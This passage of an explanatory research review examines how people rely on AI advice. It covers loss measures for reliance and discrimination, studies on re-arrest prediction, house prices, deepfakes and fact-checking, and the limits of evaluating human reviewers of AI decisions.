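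For real participants, part of the discrimination loss may reflect how hard the questions are. Knowing the answers could be defended as a fair standard because a perfect reasoner could work out every LSAT answer from the text, but such a reasoner wouldn't need the AI. Bansal and colleagues' own results, which don't depend on any benchmark, give better support for Guo and colleagues' advice. If explanations lead people to accept more of both the right and the wrong advice, they aren't helping people tell the two apart.

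### Predicting re-arrest

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, asked 531 people recruited online to predict whether police would re-arrest offenders from Pennsylvania within three years. Participants judged 14 offenders without AI and learned after each one whether they had been right. They then judged 25 more with an AI's risk estimate and no feedback. About half saw the estimate together with the offender's profile (the anchoring condition). The rest answered first, then saw the estimate and could revise (the non-anchoring condition). All participants gave both a probability and a yes/no prediction.

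The final yes/no predictions were 57.4% accurate in the anchoring condition and 57.6% in the non-anchoring condition, while the AI was about 66% accurate. Because 42% of the offenders were re-arrested, someone who always predicted "no" would have been right about 58% of the time. People who answered before seeing the AI's estimate ended up closer to it, 13.3 percentage points away on average compared with 16.1 for those who saw it at once, which was the opposite of what Fogliato and colleagues had expected. The yes/no predictions matched the AI's 65.4% of the time in both conditions.

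Their figures also allow a rough estimate of γ for the people who answered first. These participants changed 10.2% of their yes/no predictions, and the share that matched the AI's rose from 61.7% to 65.4%. This means they switched to the AI's answer in about 7% of cases and away from it in about 3%. Since they had initially disagreed with the AI in 38.3% of cases, their reliance level was about 0.18, which is low given that the AI was more accurate than they were. Switches away from the AI don't count towards γ, but they affect the final score, so any points people lose through them are part of the discrimination loss.

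Guo and colleagues report that answering first led to a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. They conclude that it brings people closer to the appropriate reliance level without necessarily helping them see where the AI is better. Their appendix on grouped cases is meant to confirm the main results, but it seems to reverse the one for reliance loss. They write there that the anchoring condition "can improve the reliance loss" compared with the non-anchoring condition, though this may be a wording error.

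The comparison is also fragile because only the non-anchoring group gave a first answer on the cases with AI advice, so Guo and colleagues had to estimate the anchoring group's first answers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a study of combining independent human and AI judgements, avoids this problem by using only the non-anchoring data. The rational baseline was also slightly higher in the anchoring condition, presumably because the AI happened to do better on the cases that group saw. The two groups' yes/no predictions matched the AI's equally often and were about equally accurate, so the difference in reliance loss on those predictions may come from the cases or the estimated first answers rather than from people's behaviour.

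Guo and colleagues also conclude that people were better at giving probabilities than at making yes/no predictions. They base this partly on the much higher scores that the probabilities received under the same rule (1 minus the squared error), but the rule produces much of that gap. Without looking at any case, someone could score 0.76 by always answering 42%, but only 0.58 by always predicting "no". A more informative result is that AI advice raised people's probability scores above those of unaided people but hardly improved their yes/no predictions.

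### Whether a loss shows human error

Unlike the ideal agent, participants know only what they knew beforehand and what researchers tell them. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can call participants' decisions biased only if the participants had enough information to identify the best choice.

They examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which had tasks with a correct answer and drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of these 39 gave participants enough information, 7 in every condition and 3 in some. Of the rest, 25 didn't, and 4 reported too little detail to tell. Only 7 of the 39 consistently evaluated participants by the scoring rule used to pay them. A study that fails these tests can still show that AI advice or an explanation changed people's accuracy,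 but it can't show that people used their information badly.

The hotel-review experiment met the standard in only some conditions. Participants who saw only the AI's answer couldn't have known that it was right 87% of the time, so it wasn't irrational for them to trust their own judgement. Those who knew the 87% figure could have followed every recommendation. They lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy by not doing so, which is much easier to call a mistake.

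In their review, Hullman and colleagues rate the information in the LSAT experiment as sufficient but its scoring as insufficient. Bansal and colleagues paid extra bonuses for reaching 30%, 50% and 85% accuracy, while Guo and colleagues measured the losses by accuracy alone. The review didn't cover the re-arrest experiment, but participants in that experiment learned that the AI's risk estimates were well calibrated, meaning that police re-arrested about 40% of the offenders to whom it gave a 40% risk. Participants could have matched the AI's accuracy by predicting re-arrest whenever its estimate was above 50%.

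Even when participants have enough information, researchers can't tell from the two losses what went wrong. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four possible causes. People may start with wrong beliefs, misread what they see, draw the wrong conclusion from it, or make a poor choice given what they believe. Misunderstanding the task can contribute to all four. Researchers can sometimes separate these causes by asking for people's beliefs as well as their decisions. In the re-arrest experiment, for example, participants predicted re-arrest for 26% of the offenders whose risk they had put below 50%. The scoring rule for yes/no predictions rewarded predicting the more likely outcome, so these participants were choosing against their own stated beliefs, and better information about the AI wouldn't necessarily have helped.

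## Information value and human oversight of AI

The two losses can show that people followed the AI on the wrong cases, but not which information they failed to use. For example, the judge who scored 69.8 on the 100 cases where an ideal agent would have scored 79 had a discrimination loss of 2.0. That loss doesn't show whether the judge overlooked the defendants' records or gave the AI's answers too little weight.

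Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure how much a piece of information could add to the decisions people already make. These are the same four researchers, and they revised the paper in 2026. They start from the idea that if people use some information, their decisions will vary with it, so an ideal agent who sees only the decisions can recover what went into them. Let R(V) be the best expected score from any action, given the information V. This R is broader than the earlier rational benchmark, which allowed only a choice between the human's answer and the AI's. The agent-complementary information value (ACIV) of a signal V over a set of decisions D is then:

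ACIV(V; D) = R(D and V) − R(D)

If ACIV is near zero, either V has little to do with the truth or the decisions already reflect it. If ACIV is large, people could in theory do better by taking V into account. R(D) may be higher than the score people get. Someone who answers every yes/no question wrongly has an R(D) of 100%, because an ideal agent could reverse their answers. So ACIV measures missing information, not how badly people use the information they have.

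If "yes" and "no" answers are equally reliable, an ideal agent who saw only the judge's final answers could do no better than copy them, for a score of 69.8. With the AI's answers as well, the agent would follow the AI every time and score 75. With the judge's first answers and the defendants' records too, the agent would score 79. The judge therefore lost 9.2 points, 5.2 from underusing the AI's answers and 4 from underusing the records. This split can change with the order in which the information is added, so for cases with several signals, Guo and colleagues suggest averaging over all the orders with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain.

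To estimate ACIV, Guo et al. train two models to predict the truth, one from the decisions alone and one from the decisions plus the signal, and compare the scores of the best actions under each model. Testing the models on new cases keeps the estimate from assuming an ideal agent who has memorised the answers. The estimate still depends on the type of model. On a set of chest X-rays, the same information had an estimated value of 0.076 with a neural network, 0.086 with linear regression and 0.108 with a method that combines many decision trees.

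### An experiment with house prices

Guo and colleagues tested the measure in a preregistered experiment with 421 people in the US. Each person guessed the prices of 12 houses from six features, then guessed again after seeing an AI's prediction. The researchers labelled two of the features, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, only as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that people would struggle to use them.

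One AI used all six features, with noise added to make it less accurate. The other used only the four that people could interpret. Both had an average error of about 14%, but the first had about 1.8 times the complementary value of the second.

Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw SHAP values, a standard explanation that shows how many dollars each feature added to the prediction or took off it. A third group saw SHAP values with highlights on the features that gave the AI information people's own guesses tended to lack. Here is how far the average error fell between the first guess and the second, in percentage points:

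| AI | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP with highlights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More complementary value | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Less complementary value | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

Across all three displays, error fell by 6.24 points with the first AI and 5.96 with the second. This difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.555), and it comes entirely from the highlights. Without highlights, the AI with less complementary value helped slightly more. So the experiment doesn't show that people benefit more from an AI just because it has information they lack.

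The evidence for the highlights is better. With the first AI, they reduced error by about one point more than SHAP alone (p = 0.002) or no explanation (p = 0.010). However, these tests treat each person's 12 guesses as independent, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Guo and colleagues also created the complementarity themselves by disguising two features, and they call the experiment a proof of concept.

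They looked for the same pattern in existing data on 1,088 people who received AI advice in four tasks. The AI had the most complementary value in a task about art, where its advice also reduced error the most. But its advice helped less than half as much in a task about census data as in one about cities, even though the AI had more complementary value in the census task.

### Deepfakes and overlooked clues

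Outside such an experiment, nobody knows in advance what information people are failing to use. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, looked for it in an existing study of deepfakes, and the 2025 paper extended the analysis. In that study, 5,524 people watched videos and estimated how likely each was to be fake. They could revise their estimates after seeing one from an AI that was about 65% accurate.

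Guo and colleagues measure the value of information on a scale from 0%, where an ideal agent sees nothing, to 100%, where it sees everyone's judgements and seven hand-labelled features of each video. The AI's predictions carried about 65% of this value, which matches the AI's accuracy only by coincidence. People's unaided judgements carried 15%. Their judgements after seeing the AI's predictions carried 30%, although they could have reached 65% by copying the AI.

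Among the video features, a flickering face was a useful clue that the AI used much better than people did. People's judgements were more closely related than the AI's to whether someone in the video had dark skin, and seeing the AI's predictions hardly changed this. The 2024 paper suggests designing explanations that draw attention to clues the AI uses well and people don't.

In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach with text, training a language model to list clues that an existing recommendation had missed and rewarding it for clues with more complementary value. They then asked 232 people to judge whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic, given the verdict of one demographic group of annotators. People were right 49.8% of the time with this verdict alone and 60.9% when they also saw the clues. When they saw direct predictions from another model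 instead of the clues, they were right 48.2% of the time, although those predictions contained the most information in theory.

### What follows for a person who checks an AI

The rational benchmark sets an upper limit on how well someone can do when checking an AI's decisions and overriding the bad ones, if they have only the recorded information and choose between the human's and the AI's answers. One can infer that if the AI is more accurate than such a reviewer, review can add at most Δ to its accuracy. If an AI is wrong 5% of the time, review can add the full 5 percentage points only if the reviewer can recognise every error.

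Another inference is that an override rate alone doesn't show whether review works. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes/no decisions and gets 30 wrong. Two reviewers each override 20 decisions, but the first is right on 18 and the second on only 2. Accuracy rises from 97% to 98.6% with the first reviewer and falls to 95.4% with the second. If Δ is zero, a reviewer who never overrides the AI may be doing as well as anyone could.

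Guo and colleagues recommend giving people information about the AI's overall accuracy when they rely on the AI at the wrong rate, and helping them tell cases apart when their discrimination is poor. They acknowledge that one remedy may affect the losses from both problems, as the accuracy statement in the hotel-review experiment seemed to do.

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Applied to advice, it makes a similar distinction between a person's ability to tell good advice from bad and their general willingness to accept advice. *Beyond AI advice* applies this distinction to AI and finds that accepting more advice improves performance when the AI is more accurate than the person.

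Signal detection theory and Guo and colleagues' framework can imply different answers about when a reviewer should accept AI advice. In signal detection theory, how readily a reviewer should accept advice depends on how well that reviewer can tell good advice from bad, whereas Guo and colleagues' appropriate reliance level depends on how well an ideal agent could.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates whether clues to a problem are accessible from whether the reviewer can detect them. In the two-loss framework, inaccessible clues reduce what review could achieve (Δ), while accessible clues that the reviewer overlooks can add to the discrimination loss.

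In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant to help them fact-check AI outputs. The assistant made people more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They relied on it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks relevant to AI safety. With AI assistance, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. This could happen if assistance made them follow the AI more often without helping them see when it was wrong. Calculating the two losses would help check that explanation.

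### When more information makes decisions worse

An ideal agent can't do worse by seeing an AI's recommendation, since the agent can always ignore it. But Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, show mathematically how a person could do worse. They model correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. For example, if a doctor and an AI use the same test result and reach the same diagnosis, the doctor may count that result twice.

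In their model, the benefit of AI assistance is the value of what the AI adds to the person's information, minus a penalty for misusing it. The person and the AI each estimate some quantity, and λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Let τ₀, τH and τA be the precision (1 divided by the variance) of the prior knowledge, the person's evidence and the AI's evidence. Alone, the person has an average squared error of 1/(τ₀ + τH). With the AI's help and correlation neglect, the error is:

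1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ₀ + τH + τA

Suppose τ₀ and τH are both 1, τA is 0.5 and λ is 0.8. The person's error is 0.5 without the AI. An ideal agent could use the AI to reduce the error to 0.493, but a person who neglects the overlap increases it to 0.528.

If λ is below one half, AI assistance always helps such a person. If λ is above one half, it helps only if τA is greater than (τ₀ + τH)(2λ − 1), so a weak AI does harm. If the overlap is large enough, the assisted person never does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss and designing interfaces that separate new evidence from old.

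The model implies that when a reviewer and an AI have read the same file, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. This result is theoretical, and the model assumes that people know how reliable each source is and misjudge only how much the sources' information overlaps, whereas real reviewers may misjudge both.

### Sending only some cases to people

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied whether people should review every case. They asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements from Wikipedia were true. Participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true and could look things up. GPT-4o was a leading language model in mid-2024.

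When the AI put this probability below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better by following it. When it was at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues then tested several ways of dividing the work with a new group of participants:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| People, without seeing the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, after seeing it | 72.3% |
| The AI (calculated, not tested) | 73.3% |
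| The AI if confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI if confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and send the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's probability on those uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which may be chance. The policy may have worked best because a fixed rule replaced people's poor judgments about when to trust the AI. The drawback is that nobody reviews the AI's confident mistakes, so the policy depends on how accurate the AI's confidence estimates are.

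Agarwal and colleagues also estimated why people gave the AI too little weight. Correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI's information would have raised it by only 0.1. So telling reviewers how accurate the AI is may not correct their reliance rate, and they may need to learn how accurate they are themselves. An earlier study of radiologists, which Agarwal and Moehring worked on, found the opposite problem, so professionals may need different information from amateurs.

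People can contribute less as AI improves. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model as of mid-2026, was right on 86.4% of the statements when it could search the web. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the best policy would send 13.9% of cases to people but would gain only about 0.4 percentage points over full automation. If people decided every case after seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than Sol's alone. These estimates assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

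### What the measure needs and leaves out

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, criticise measures of complementary performance, and much of their criticism applies to the two losses. These measures summarise past cases, so a reviewer can't use them to decide whom to trust on a new one. They may also stop being accurate when developers update the AI, when people learn or when the mix of cases changes. They count only accuracy and leave out effort, accountability and fairness. For example, overall accuracy can rise while the gap between different groups' error rates widens.

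A different payoff could cover some of what is missing, for example by including a penalty for the reviewer's time, which can be considerable. In the fact-checking experiment, automating the confident cases reduced the average time people spent per statement from 45 seconds to 20. But people would first have to agree on the payoff, and a doctor may weigh a missed diagnosis differently for a young patient than for an old one.

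Guo and colleagues' partial solution is to check whether one source of information is more valuable than another under every reasonable payoff. One of the five AI models they compared on chest X-rays passed this test. Fairness is harder to include because it depends on how errors fall across many cases, and a payoff scores one case at a time. Ferrario and colleagues would treat past complementary performance as one sign of reliability alongside others such as training, monitoring and audits.

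The hardest requirement to meet is knowing the correct answers. Reviewers don't need them when they decide, but someone has to establish them later to calculate the scores. Even a good answer key can have flaws. When Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels. A reviewer who rightly accepted Sol's answers in those cases would appear to have missed errors. In the toxicity experiment, the "truth" was the majority vote of all annotators, so accuracy meant agreeing with the majority.

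If nobody can establish the truth, researchers can't calculate Δ, the two losses, or the complementary value of any information. They can still calculate the reliance level, since it depends only on which answers people chose, but it would be the same for the good and the bad reviewer, who made 20 overrides each. Using the reviewer's own verdict as the truth doesn't help, because any error the reviewer and the AI share would then count as correct.

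This problem may become more common because, as Shi and colleagues note, reviewers face longer and more complex outputs with each new generation of models. One partial solution is to plant known errors, as in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that check recommendations. But a reviewer who catches the planted errors may still miss the ones the AI makes on its own.
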